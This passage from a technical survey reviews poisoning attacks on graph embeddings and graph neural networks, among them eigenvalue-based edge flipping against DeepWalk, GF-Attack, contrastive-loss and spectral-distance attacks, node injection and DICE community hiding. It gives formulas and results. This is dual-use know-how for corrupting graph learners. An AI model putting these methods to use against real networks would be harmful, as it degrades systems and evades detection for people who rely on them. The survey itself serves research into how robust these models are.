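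The formula uses only two entries of each eigenvector, so the computation needed to update an eigenvalue does not grow with the graph. This is possible because the formula treats $A$ and $D$ separately. A flip changes only two entries in each of them, whereas it rescales whole rows and columns of the more usual normalised matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$.

On the six-node graph, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.795, −0.167, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.629. The eigenvector for 0.795 has the entry 0.315 at nodes 1 and 2, 0.186 at node 3, −0.186 at node 4, and −0.315 at nodes 5 and 6, so its sign separates the two triangles. For adding the edge 1-6, the formula gives

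$$\Delta\lambda\approx 2(0.315)(-0.315)-0.795\,(0.315^2+0.315^2)\approx-0.356,$$

which puts the new eigenvalue at 0.440 (before rounding). The true value is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.577. The estimate has the right direction but overstates the drop by more than 60 per cent.

The gap is large because a single flip is a large change to such a small graph. The new edge raises the degrees of nodes 1 and 6 by half and gives the triangles a second bridge, so the eigenvector changes considerably, which the derivation ignored. Under the scaling above, the degree-weighted average of an eigenvector's squared entries is $1/\mathrm{vol}(A)$. This is 1/14 here and about 1/16,000 on Cora, where a typical flip has little effect. In 5,000 random flips on Cora, the error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This is only partly reassuring, because the changes the attacker wants to rank are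 also tiny compared with the eigenvalues.

Whether the drop from 0.795 helps the attacker depends on $K$. With one number per node, the embedding discards this eigenvalue, so lowering it makes the graph easier to embed by this measure. Deleting the bridge 3-4 makes the graph harder to embed, because it raises the eigenvalue to 1 (the estimate is 0.919). With two or more numbers per node, the embedding keeps this eigenvalue, and the attacker has to look at the others. An attacker who uses the loss to choose an edit can therefore pick a different one from the edit that would most confuse someone looking for the two communities.

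### Choosing which edges to flip

To get from eigenvalues back to the loss, the attack uses an upper bound on each singular value of $M$ without its leading constant:

$$\tilde\sigma_p=\frac{1}{d'_{\min}}\left|\sum_{r=1}^{T}(\tilde\lambda'_{p})^{r}\right|,$$

where $\tilde\lambda'_p$ is an estimated eigenvalue after the flip, $d'_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the changed graph, and the results are sorted from largest to smallest. The score of a flip is then

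$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)+2\Delta w}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\tilde\sigma_p^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

The bound can be crude. For example, deleting the edge 1-2 from the six-node graph lowers the smallest degree from 2 to 1, which doubles the factor in front of every singular value, however the eigenvalues change.

The attack scores each candidate flip on its own and takes the $f$ with the highest scores. When deleting edges, it considers all but one randomly chosen edge per node, so that no node ends up isolated. When adding edges, it considers 20,000 random pairs of unlinked nodes, about 0.5% of those available on Cora. Scoring flips one at a time ignores how they interact, but recalculating the exact eigenvalues from time to time brought no benefit. The eigenvalue calculations take a few seconds. Bojchevski and Günnemann also tried adding several times $f$ random edges and then removing all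 but $f$ of them, which worked better than choosing the additions directly.

Despite these shortcuts, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the real loss on 20,000 random candidate flips from Cora with $K=32$. An alternative that estimated the change in $\hat M$ and followed its gradient had a correlation of only 0.11, even though it kept the logarithm. A gradient describes an infinitesimal change to an edge, but the attacker has to add or remove a whole edge.

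This attack needs no labels. Chang and colleagues and *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* call it a black-box attack, but its score takes DeepWalk's window $T$ and dimension $K$ as inputs. Of DeepWalk's settings in the formula, only $b$ does not affect which edges are chosen, because changing it scales every score by the same factor.

### What the attack did on three networks

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the attack on a version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, Citeseer with 2,110 papers and 3,668 edges, and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs and 16,714 edges. They used $T=5$, $b=5$ and $K=64$. After each attack, they retrained ordinary DeepWalk embeddings on the changed graph and fitted a logistic regression to predict the labels. For comparison, they also flipped edges chosen at random, by the degrees of their endpoints, or by centrality, a measure of how important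 an edge's position is.

On PolBlogs, adding 6 per cent more edges (about 1,000) lowered classification performance by more than 23 per cent. Deleting edges lowered it much less. On Cora, the attack caused up to about 5 per cent more damage than the strongest simple method, a rather modest gain given how much mathematics the attack requires.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, deleted half of all edges at random and found that accuracy fell by an average of 9.63 percentage points for DeepWalk and 9.84 for node2vec across four networks. Changing 6 per cent of the edges, chosen using knowledge of the embedding method, appears able to do more harm than this random deletion. The comparison is loose, because the 6 per cent figure comes from PolBlogs, a different network, and that test added edges instead of removing them.

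Of the simple methods for choosing which edges to remove, choosing by degree raised the loss the most, but it did not lower classification accuracy the most. Bojchevski and Günnemann treat classification as a proxy for the quality of the embedding and say that this version of the attack did not aim to damage classification.

They also restricted the attacker by marking 10, 25 or 50 per cent of Cora's nodes, chosen at random, as off limits and discarding every flip that involved one of them. The attack did less damage as the off-limits share grew, but it still beat the simple methods at every level. Marking half the nodes rules out about three quarters of all pairs, but the attacker still controls some 1,400 papers, far more than the few dozen accounts a spammer might have.

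The owner of a graph could not catch such edits by filtering edges on degree or centrality. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring edges on Cora, their endpoints had low, medium and high degrees, and the edges' centrality was distributed much like that of the other edges. An attacker without the eigenvalue calculation could not use these measures to find the high-scoring edges either.

### Aiming at one node or one link

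To get a particular node mislabeled, the attacker needs to know how that node's vector will move, and therefore how the eigenvectors will change. Bojchevski and Günnemann also derive an estimate of this change. It requires a computationally intensive matrix calculation for each eigenvector, but the attacker can reuse the result for every flip, and the whole computation takes a few minutes.

For each target node, the attack considers only flips involving that node. It trains a classifier on the clean embedding, estimates the node's vector after each flip, and picks the flips that most reduce the classifier's margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label. This version uses labels, so its assumptions are stronger than those of the general attack.

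With every node on Cora as a potential target, the attack caused 77.89 per cent to be misclassified on average, compared with 33.64 per cent for random flips. Nodes with few neighbours were easier to attack. The attack sometimes succeeded even on the nodes with the most neighbours, where the simple methods never did. The budget was the target's degree plus three flips, intended to keep degrees from changing noticeably. This is generous, because it lets the attack replace more than half of a node's neighbours while leaving its degree about the same, or delete all but one of its edges with flips to spare.

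The attack on link prediction targets a tenth of Cora's edges and three times as many unlinked pairs. It tries to make the linked pairs look less likely to be linked and the unlinked pairs more likely, without changing any target directly. Flipping about 12.5 per cent of the edges lowered average precision, which measures how well true links rank above false ones, by almost 10 per cent. Here removing edges did more harm than adding them, the reverse of the result on PolBlogs.

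### Following the gradient through the factorisation

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, also started from the matrix that DeepWalk factorises, but they did use gradients. (This Sun is not the first author of the survey.) They let each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1, improved the attack in many small steps, and then converted the result back into whole edges.

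The attacker's goal in this case is a set of link predictions. Training produces a vector $X_i$ for each node and a second vector $Y_j$ for each node in its role as context, chosen so that $X_i\cdot Y_j$ is close to the matrix entry $\hat M_{ij}$. At the best fit, the remaining errors must balance out:

$$\sum_{j}\left(\hat M_{ij}-X_i\cdot Y_j\right)Y_j=0.$$

The sum covers the non-zero entries in row $i$. If the context vectors stay fixed, this condition says how $X_i$ responds to a change in the matrix:

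$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial\hat M_{ij}}=\left(\sum_{k}Y_kY_k^{\top}\right)^{-1}Y_j.$$

The chain rule then connects the link predictions to the vectors, the vectors to $\hat M$, and $\hat M$ to the edges. When differentiating $\hat M$ with respect to the edges, Sun, Tang and colleagues treat the degrees and the volume as constants, although adding or deleting any edge changes them. They start absent edges at a small value such as 0.001 because an entry of zero would get no gradient. After the last optimization step, the attacker adds the absent edges whose values are closest to 1, or deletes the existing edges whose values are closest to 0.

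On Cora, the average precision of DeepWalk's link predictions fell from 0.917 to 0.503 after the attack added 300 edges, while adding 300 random edges gave 0.922. The test contained equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, so 0.503 is about what random guessing would achieve. When the attack deleted 300 edges instead, average precision fell only to 0.835. LINE's average precision fell less, from 0.909 to 0.766 with 300 additions and to 0.861 with 300 deletions.

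These figures look far worse for DeepWalk than the 10 per cent drop in the 2019 study, but the attacker here knew exactly which pairs would be tested and optimised against them. The attacker in Bojchevski and Günnemann's link attack also knew the target pairs, but they used a different version of Cora and a different mix of linked and unlinked pairs. Neither paper compares its attack with the other, so the results do not show which is stronger.

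Sun, Tang and colleagues also examined which edges the attack chose in a network of 1,000 researchers, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security. The network had 27,260 co-author links within the fields and 1,014 between them. Of the 40 best edges to add, 39 joined the two fields. In another test, the attacker wanted to make a link between two Stanford professors, John Mitchell and Trevor Hastie, look less likely, but could not change either professor's own links. Deleting a few other people's links lowered the pair's similarity score from 0.67 to 0.37. The first two links deleted were on the shortest path between the professors.

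To make a link between two nodes look more likely, the attack mostly connected each node to the other's neighbours. A simple method did about as well using personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them when the walk keeps returning to a chosen node. Knowing the exact embedding method therefore seems to have helped little, at least for this goal.

### Adding labels to the attack

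Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, gave the attacker the node labels instead of the details of the embedding method. They reasoned that walk-based embeddings work because linked nodes tend to share a label, a tendency called homophily, and that an attacker should therefore weaken it. If $h_i$ is the share of node $i$'s neighbours that have the same label as $i$, their score amounts to

$$\theta=\left(\sum_i h_i^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

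The attack tries each candidate flip, recalculates $\theta$ and keeps the flips that lower it most. (The paper's text describes a ratio of same-label to different-label neighbours, but the formula divides by all neighbours.) If each triangle in the six-node graph has its own label, $\theta$ starts at 2.21. Adding the edge 1-6 lowers it to 1.94, and no other single flip lowers it further. Deleting the bridge raises it to 2.45, so an attacker using this score would never delete it. For a one-dimensional embedding, however, the eigenvalue calculation ranked that deletion above adding 1-6.

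Gupta and Chakraborty call their attack black-box because it doesn't use knowledge of the embedding algorithm. It requires the labels instead, and it fails against any learner that doesn't depend on homophily. A second version needs only a tenth of the labels and predicts the rest with a classifier trained on DeepWalk vectors, so it does rely on a particular embedding method.

They compared the attack with Bojchevski and Günnemann's by making 1,000 flips on Cora, retraining DeepWalk and measuring micro-F1, where lower scores mean more damage:

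| Attack on Cora | Edges added | Edges removed | Both allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random flips | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DeepWalk's loss, no labels (2019) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Homophily, all labels (2021) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Using labels made additions much more effective, but the attack without labels was slightly better at removals. Surprisingly, random additions did more harm than those chosen through DeepWalk's loss. This may be because a random new edge on Cora usually joins papers on different subjects, which blurs the communities the classifier needs, while the loss does not specifically favour such edges. Gupta and Chakraborty also don't say whether they used the stronger add-and-remove variant. Either way, the 2019 attack's advantage over random additions does not seem to hold in every set-up.

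### What later work improved

By 2022, much of the interest in label-free embeddings had moved to graph contrastive learning. This method makes two randomly altered copies of a graph and trains a network, often a GCN, to give each node similar vectors in both copies and vectors unlike those of other nodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) attack the contrastive loss directly in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*. They compute the gradient of this loss for the edges of both copies, add the two gradients so that the effects of the random alterations partly cancel, flip the single best edge and retrain. Making 100 flips takes 100 rounds of training, so the attack is far slower than one that scores all flips from a single set of eigenvectors.

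With a budget of 10 per cent of Cora's edges, the newer attack reduced the classification accuracy of GCA, a contrastive method, to 0.681. Bojchevski and Günnemann's older attack left accuracy at 0.767 with the same budget, no lower than the 0.749 it produced with 1 per cent of the edges. *EdgePruner* (2023), which proposes pruning poisoned edges as a defence for contrastive learning, attributes this weakness to the older attack's reliance on random walks alone.

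The attack designed for DeepWalk reduced DeepWalk's classification accuracy only slightly more than the newer attack did, to 0.628 compared with 0.638. It was less effective against link prediction, leaving the area under the curve at 0.881 compared with 0.839. Metattack, which uses labels and a GCN as a surrogate, reduced DeepWalk's classification accuracy to 0.555. These results suggest that labels helped the attacker more than knowing the victim's method did.

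Labels can also bias an attack towards the nodes that have them. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) examined Metattack and similar attacks, which trace the gradient back through a model's training. Metattack added or removed about 180 edges in Citeseer, equal to 5 per cent of the total. On average, fewer than one of these changes was between two unlabelled nodes, although nine tenths of the nodes had no label. The surrogate model trains only on labelled nodes, which biases the gradient towards them. Adding a contrastive loss that covers all the nodes removed much of the bias and made the attack stronger. The 2019 attack did not have this problem because DeepWalk's loss already covers all the nodes.

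*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends the label-free approach to graph convolutional networks. Its attack, Prob-PGD, searches for the edge changes that shift the network's output vectors most on average over the distribution of node features. The attacker doesn't need a downstream task but must know the filter, which is the function of the graph that the network applies to those features.

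There is less evidence on how well other embedding methods withstand this kind of attack. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, tested nine methods, including several based on factorisation, but used only simple rules to choose the edges and left attacks that optimise a loss to future work.

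## Attacking through a stand-in for the unknown model

An attacker who does not know how the victim computes its embeddings cannot directly maximise the victim's loss, and without labels or predictions cannot count its errors either. The attacker can still choose a quantity that depends only on the graph, change the graph to make that quantity worse, and hope that the victim gets worse too. The quantity may be the loss of a model that the attacker trains, or a formula that involves no training. Chen and colleagues note in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* that attackers know everything about a surrogate they built, so attacking it is a white-box problem. They do not know how closely the victim resembles the surrogate.

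### A graph filter in place of the model

Chang and colleagues introduced GF-Attack in 2019, and *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) extended it. The attacker can read the edges and node features but not the parameters, labels or predictions. Chang and colleagues call this setting "restricted black-box".

Each signal in GF-Attack is a list with one number per node, such as how often a certain word occurs in each paper. The filter is a matrix that replaces each node's number with a weighted mix of numbers from nearby nodes. Chang and colleagues write many embedding methods in the form

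$$Z=\sigma\big(h(S)\,X\,\Theta\big),$$

where $X$ holds the input signals, $\Theta$ holds weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function. The matrix $S$ mixes each node with its direct neighbours, and the polynomial $h$ extends this to nodes several steps away. The attacker can compute $h(S)$ from the graph, so the attack targets the filter and ignores $\Theta$ and $\sigma$.

Let $\hat A=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ be the normalised adjacency matrix, and let $T$ be the number of layers in a GCN or the size of DeepWalk's window. The two filters are

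$$h_{\text{GCN}}=(\hat A+I)^{T},\qquad h_{\text{DeepWalk}}=\frac1T\sum_{r=1}^{T}(D^{-1}A)^{r}.$$

The filter used for GCN is that of SGC, a simplified GCN with no nonlinear function between its layers. Chang and colleagues assume that an ordinary GCN filters signals similarly. DeepWalk uses no features, so its input is the identity matrix divided by $b$. The general form then gives the matrix that DeepWalk factorises when $\Theta=\mathrm{vol}(A)D^{-1}$ and $\sigma$ is a logarithm.

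The attacker still needs a measure of damage. Good embeddings tend to have low rank, so GF-Attack measures how much of the filtered signal a rank-$K$ approximation misses. Both filters depend on the eigenvalues $\lambda_p$ of $\hat A$. If $g(\lambda_p)$ is the strength with which the filter passes the pattern in eigenvector $u_p$, the missing part is

$$\sum_{p=K+1}^{n}g(\lambda'_p)^2\,\lVert u_p'^{\top}X\rVert^2\ \le\ \sum_{p=K+1}^{n}g(\lambda'_p)^2\cdot\sum_{p=K+1}^{n}\lVert u_p'^{\top}X\rVert^2,$$

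where the primes mark the changed graph. The attack maximises the right-hand side, because the left is harder to optimise. For a GCN, $g(\lambda)=(\lambda+1)^T$. For DeepWalk, $g(\lambda)$ is roughly $\lvert\lambda+\dots+\lambda^T\rvert/(T\,d_{\min})$, which makes the first sum almost the square of Bojchevski and Günnemann's score.

Because of this switch to an upper bound, GF-Attack as written chooses its edges from the graph's structure alone, even though it requires the features. Neither paper mentions this. On the left of the bound, the features determine how much each eigenvalue counts. On the right, they appear only in the second sum. The algorithm never recalculates the eigenvectors in that sum, so the sum is the same for every candidate flip and cannot change the ranking.

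To get a target node mislabeled, the attack scores every edge flip that has the target at one end, using eigenvalues estimated with the same formula as the DeepWalk attack, and keeps the highest-scoring flips. The score measures damage to the embedding of the whole graph, and the target determines only which flips are candidates. The attack therefore relies on the assumption that the candidates that most damage the whole embedding will also harm the target.

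In the 2021 experiments, the attacker could flip one edge per target. Chang and colleagues then retrained each victim on the changed graph. The table shows how many percentage points each victim's accuracy fell on Cora. ChebyNet is a graph network that learns the shape of its filter.

| Attack on Cora, one flip per target | GCN | SGC | ChebyNet | DeepWalk | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack (%) | 80.20 | 78.82 | 80.33 | 77.23 | 76.75 |
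| Random flip | −1.81 | −2.01 | −2.30 | −1.84 | −2.61 |
| Flip chosen by degree | −3.50 | −6.06 | −5.59 | −2.91 | −4.59 |
| RL-S2V | −4.10 | −5.12 | −6.48 | −4.52 | −5.39 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | −3.89 | −6.54 | −8.10 | −8.63 | −7.12 |
| GF-Attack | −5.56 | −7.09 | −9.10 | −9.95 | −9.74 |

GF-Attack did the most damage here and in nine of the ten comparisons on Citeseer and Pubmed, another citation network. The exception was DeepWalk on Citeseer, where Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack lowered accuracy by 13.24 points and GF-Attack by 12.38. When the victim models kept the weights they had learned from the clean graph, GF-Attack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 4.76 points. In Chang and colleagues' 2019 tests on Citeseer, GF-Attack took about 13 seconds per target, compared with 147 seconds for Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack.

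### Whether GF-Attack needs to know the kind of victim

In the 2019 version, the attacker had to choose the GCN loss or the DeepWalk loss to suit the victim model, and assume a number of layers or a window size. The 2021 version doesn't require the attacker to know the number of layers or the window size. If all the eigenvalues left in the sum are negative, $(\lambda+1)^{2T}$ shrinks as $T$ grows, so the loss for a deep GCN is a lower bound on the loss for a shallower one. An attacker who doesn't know the depth can therefore assume a large $T$. Against GCNs and SGCs with two to five layers, the loss for $T=5$ did the most damage in most cases.

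The 2021 paper is inconsistent about the type of victim model. Its algorithm still selects the loss according to the assumed type, but its main experiments use the GCN loss against all five victims, including DeepWalk and LINE. The figures in the table are therefore for attacks that were not adapted to the victim.

Using the wrong filter seems to have weakened the attack on DeepWalk only a little. With the matching loss in 2019, DeepWalk dropped 5.31 points on Cora, 12.50 on Citeseer and 7.43 on Pubmed. With the GCN loss in 2021, it dropped 9.95, 12.38 and 7.14. The attack did less damage to LINE than before, especially on Citeseer, where the drop shrank from 22.11 points to 10.91. However, the training settings had also changed, and the damage that RL-S2V did to LINE on Citeseer halved too, from 20.10 points to 10.05, so the mismatched filter is probably not the main reason.

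The six-node graph shows why one filter can stand in for another, though imperfectly. With $T=2$, the GCN filter passes the patterns for the graph's six eigenvalues (1, 0.795, −0.167, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.629) with strengths 4, 3.22, 0.69, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.14. DeepWalk's filter passes them with strengths 1, 0.71, 0.07, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12 (leaving out the factor for the smallest degree). Both filters keep mainly the first two patterns, so a rank-2 approximation suits both. Among the other four, however, the GCN filter passes the pattern for −0.167 most strongly and DeepWalk's passes it most weakly, so the best flips under the two losses may differ.

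On this evidence, the attacker doesn't need to know which filter the victim model uses, but must still assume that the model acts like some filter built from the graph's eigenvalues. The five victim models that Chang and colleagues chose can all be written in this form, so their experiments can't show what happens when the assumption fails.

### A surrogate that trains without labels

The 2019 GF-Attack paper asserts that an attacker with so little information cannot even build a surrogate model. Contrastive learning offers a way to build one, because it requires no labels, and Zhang and colleagues use its loss to choose edges. Let $z_i$ and $z'_i$ be node $i$'s vectors in the two altered copies of the graph, let $s$ be their cosine similarity, and let $\tau$ be a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar pairs. The loss for node $i$ in the first copy is

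$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i,z'_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j\ne i}\left(e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\tau}+e^{s(z_i,z'_j)/\tau}\right)}.$$

The loss is small when a node resembles itself in the other copy and resembles few other nodes. The full loss adds the corresponding term for the second copy and sums over all nodes.

The attack adds the gradients from the two copies because either one can be misleading on its own. Suppose the copies differ only in one edge, which is present in the first and missing from the second. The network would fit best if the copies matched, so the gradient for that edge is large and negative in the first copy and large and positive in the second, even if the edge is unimportant. The two values nearly cancel when added. Zhang and colleagues also repeat the calculation for several random pairs of copies and add the results. The attack never flips the same edge twice.

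The attacker needs all the edges and any node features. PolBlogs has no features, so Zhang and colleagues gave each blog 32 random numbers. The gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

The next table compares attacks that each changed up to 10 per cent of the edges before GCA trained on the graph. It gives classification accuracy before the slash and the area under the curve for link prediction after it. Lower numbers mean more damage.

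| Attack | Uses labels | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Yes | 0.617 / 0.850 | 0.295 / 0.854 | 0.801 / 0.864 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.724 / 0.859 | 0.525 / 0.868 | 0.739 / 0.835 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | No | 0.767 / 0.910 | 0.661 / 0.920 | 0.789 / 0.859 |
| Contrastive loss | No | 0.681 / 0.842 | 0.537 / 0.861 | 0.773 / 0.856 |

For classification, labels gave the attacker a large advantage on CiteSeer, where GCA's accuracy after Metattack, which uses labels, was barely half its accuracy after the contrastive attack. For link prediction, the contrastive attack was competitive, and on Cora it did the most damage of the four attacks. This makes sense because Metattack optimises a classification error, while the contrastive loss is not specific to any task.

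These results are limited evidence about attacks on unknown models, because in the main tests the attacker optimised the same kind of loss as the victim. GCA is a contrastive learner with a GCN inside, and Zhang and colleagues describe the network they retrain after each flip as "the target model". The surrogate stood in for a different kind of model only when they trained DeepWalk and an ordinary GCN on the poisoned Cora graph. With 10 per cent of edges changed, the GCN's accuracy was 0.769 under their attack, compared with 0.795 under Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack and 0.633 under Metattack.

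An attacker can also run a gradient attack by guessing the missing labels. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses such guesses, called pseudo-labels, and sends no queries to the victim model. The attack depends on the guesses being good enough for the gradient to point towards harmful edges.

### Moving the graph's spectrum

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, do without a trained surrogate. They reason that a GCN filters signals according to the graph's spectrum, the list of its eigenvalues, so an attacker should change the spectrum as much as possible. Their objective is

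$$\mathcal D=\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n}(\lambda_p-\lambda'_p)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Lin and colleagues define the spectral distance with the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian $I-\hat A$. These are $1-\lambda_p$, so the distance is the same as with $\lambda_p$. It counts a rise in an eigenvalue the same as an equal fall. GF-Attack counts only the eigenvalues that a low-rank approximation discards, and is designed to make the filter pass the corresponding patterns more strongly.

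The attack, called SPAC, gives each possible flip a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values by gradient ascent for 100 steps. It then treats the values as probabilities and draws the flips at random. The gradient is simple because the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is $u_pu_p^{\top}$. This formula holds only if no eigenvalue repeats, but symmetric graphs often have repeated eigenvalues, as the six-node graph does with −0.5. Lin and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to the adjacency matrix.

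Computing all the eigenvalues at every step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. A faster version tracks only the 128 lowest and 64 highest Laplacian eigenvalues, recalculates them every ten steps and estimates them in between. On Cora, this cut the running time from 213 to 75 seconds.

SPAC needs only the edges. Lin and colleagues tested it by training a two-layer GCN on graphs with up to 5 per cent of the edges changed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN then mislabelled. BlogCatalog is a network of 5,196 bloggers, and Meta-Self is a version of Metattack that uses the labels predicted by a trained GCN.

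| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random flips | 18.9 | 30.9 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 30.6 |
| GF-Attack | 19.5 | 30.6 | 20.2 | 33.4 |
| SPAC | 22.2 | 33.8 | 23.4 | 47.8 |
| Meta-Self | 42.7 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 59.0 |
| Meta-Self with spectral distance added | 48.9 | 50.8 | 47.2 | 59.9 |

SPAC beat GF-Attack on all four networks, but GF-Attack was designed to attack one node at a time. On Cora, however, SPAC raised the error rate by less than 4 percentage points, while Meta-Self raised it by 24. Adding the spectral distance to Meta-Self's objective noticeably strengthened the attack on Cora, made little difference on Citeseer and BlogCatalog, and slightly weakened it on PolBlogs.

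A large change in the spectrum is not always harmful. Of all the single flips on the six-node graph, deleting the bridge 3-4 moves the spectrum furthest, by 0.41, while adding a second bridge 1-6 moves it by 0.33. An attacker who maximised the distance would therefore delete the bridge, which separates the two triangles completely and makes the communities easier to find. This usually does not seem to happen on larger graphs. When Lin and colleagues plotted the attack's flips on a random graph with visible clusters, the attack had added edges between clusters and removed edges within them.

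An attack can also do serious harm without changing the spectrum. Suppose the attacker swaps all the links of nodes 2 and 5. The graph has the same shape as before, so its eigenvalues are identical and the spectral distance is zero. But nodes 2 and 5 are now in each other's communities, and a classifier that relies on links would probably mislabel both. Eigenvalues describe a graph's shape but not which node is where. That information is in the eigenvectors, which Lin and colleagues left to future work. They describe SPAC as model-agnostic, but they also left tests on a wider range of embedding models for later.

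### When the attacker can see the victim's outputs

An attacker who can see the victim's output vectors needs to guess less. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) attacks a trained graph network this way with a single query. The attacker obtains the network's final output for every node, then adds new nodes with chosen links to the graph, without altering existing edges. This is an evasion attack, so it would have no effect on DeepWalk's stored vectors.

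Kohli and Sikdar derive the attack for a two-layer SGC, whose output is $Z=\hat A^2H$ with $H=X\Theta$. Let $B$ hold the weights of the links between existing nodes and injected nodes, and let the injected nodes have only zeros as features. If the links enter the normalised matrix directly, the existing nodes' output becomes

$$Z'=Z+BB^{\top}H.$$

In the first layer, each injected node collects a weighted sum of the vectors of the nodes it links to. In the second layer, it sends that sum back to all of them. With a limit $\lVert B\rVert_F\le\beta$ on the total weight, $B=\beta\,u_1v^{\top}$ produces the largest change, where $u_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $HH^{\top}$ and $v$ is any unit vector. This links each injected node to the existing nodes in proportion to their entries in $u_1$.

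The attacker can't see $H$, which depends on the learned weights, so the attack uses the leading eigenvector of $ZZ^{\top}$ instead. If the network outputs one number per node, this eigenvector is the list of outputs, rescaled. Kohli and Sikdar justify the substitution with an inequality, but its last step equates the attack's effect with a quantity that the budget already fixes, so the case for the substitution depends on the experiments. Because a network may not accept negative links, the attack chooses the eigenvector's sign so that most entries are positive and sets any negative entries to zero.

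The first target was an SGC with 86.9 per cent accuracy on Cora. Injecting 135 nodes, or 5 per cent of the graph, lowered accuracy by 41.6 percentage points. The best of four more elaborate injection attacks lowered it by 28.3 points. With only 27 injected nodes, however, the simpler attack lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for that more elaborate attack.

Most of the damage seems to come from the kind of link, not the eigenvector. Each injected node can have weak, fractional links to a large part of the graph, and 135 such nodes with random link weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points without using the victim's outputs. Kohli and Sikdar also tested the attack on traffic forecasting, where networks normally accept weighted links. On the biggest road network, the average error was 3.49 before the attack. At the largest budget, their attack raised it by 2.28, random weights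 by 5.21, and weights based on node degree by 6.22. On two smaller road networks, the eigenvector did better than random weights.

The attack's effect also depends on how the victim model combines the vectors of a node's neighbours. Injecting 135 nodes into Cora lowered accuracy by 50 points for GIN, which adds the vectors, but by only 3 for GraphSAGE, which averages them. When Kohli and Sikdar swapped the two rules, GIN lost about 5 points and GraphSAGE lost 49. Averaging was not a reliable protection, though. Giving the injected nodes random features instead of zeros lowered the original GraphSAGE's accuracy by 55 points, and random links lowered it by almost as much.

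Kohli and Sikdar call their setting "black-box" for tasks that label nodes and "restricted black-box" for tasks that label whole graphs. Chang and colleagues use "restricted black-box" for an attacker who cannot see any predictions and so could not carry out the PEANUT attack. An attacker who can see the outputs has less to guess about what the victim model has learned, but still has to assume that the model passes vectors along links roughly as an SGC does and that it will accept fractional links.

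### The property behind each stand-in

These attacks replace the victim model's unknown loss with a property that many learners are assumed to use. GF-Attack assumes that useful embeddings have low rank. The contrastive attack assumes that a node should stay recognisable after small changes to the graph, and SPAC assumes that learners depend on the graph's spectrum.

These assumptions overlap despite their different formulas, because all three attacks use the normalised adjacency matrix or something close to it. GF-Attack and SPAC score edits by this matrix's eigenvalues, and the surrogate in the contrastive attack is a GCN, which multiplies by nearly the same matrix at every layer. Among the victims, GCN, SGC, ChebyNet and GCA also use a version of it, and DeepWalk and LINE use $D^{-1}A$, which has the same eigenvalues. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the victim's exact method,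 but the experiments support this only for victims that spread information along edges in a similar way.

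## Poisoning guided by graph statistics alone

Some attackers decide which edges to change by counting links, measuring how far apart nodes are or finding densely linked groups, without computing eigenvalues or training a surrogate. Spectral-distance attacks also need only the edges, but they score them with the eigenvalues of a matrix that GCNs use. The simpler methods need little computation, and an ordinary user could carry out some of them by hand. Their success depends on whether the learner relies on the statistic the attacker disturbs.

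### Hiding a community

In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) designed DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally") for groups that want to hide from social network analysis. With a budget of $b$ changes, the members remove $d$ links among themselves, then add $b-d$ links to people outside the group. On Facebook, they would unfriend some members and send friend requests to outsiders. Choosing the links at random works well enough, so the members need to know who belongs to the group but very little about the rest of the network.

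The idea comes from modularity, a score that many community-detection algorithms try to maximise. It compares the share of edges that fall inside communities with the share expected if the edges were random and every node kept its degree:

$$Q=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside community $c$, and $D_c$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. In the six-node graph, each triangle has three of the seven edges and half of the total degree, so $Q=2(3/7-1/4)=0.357$. Adding the edge 1-6 lowers $Q$ to 0.250, and then removing the edge 1-2 lowers it to 0.204.

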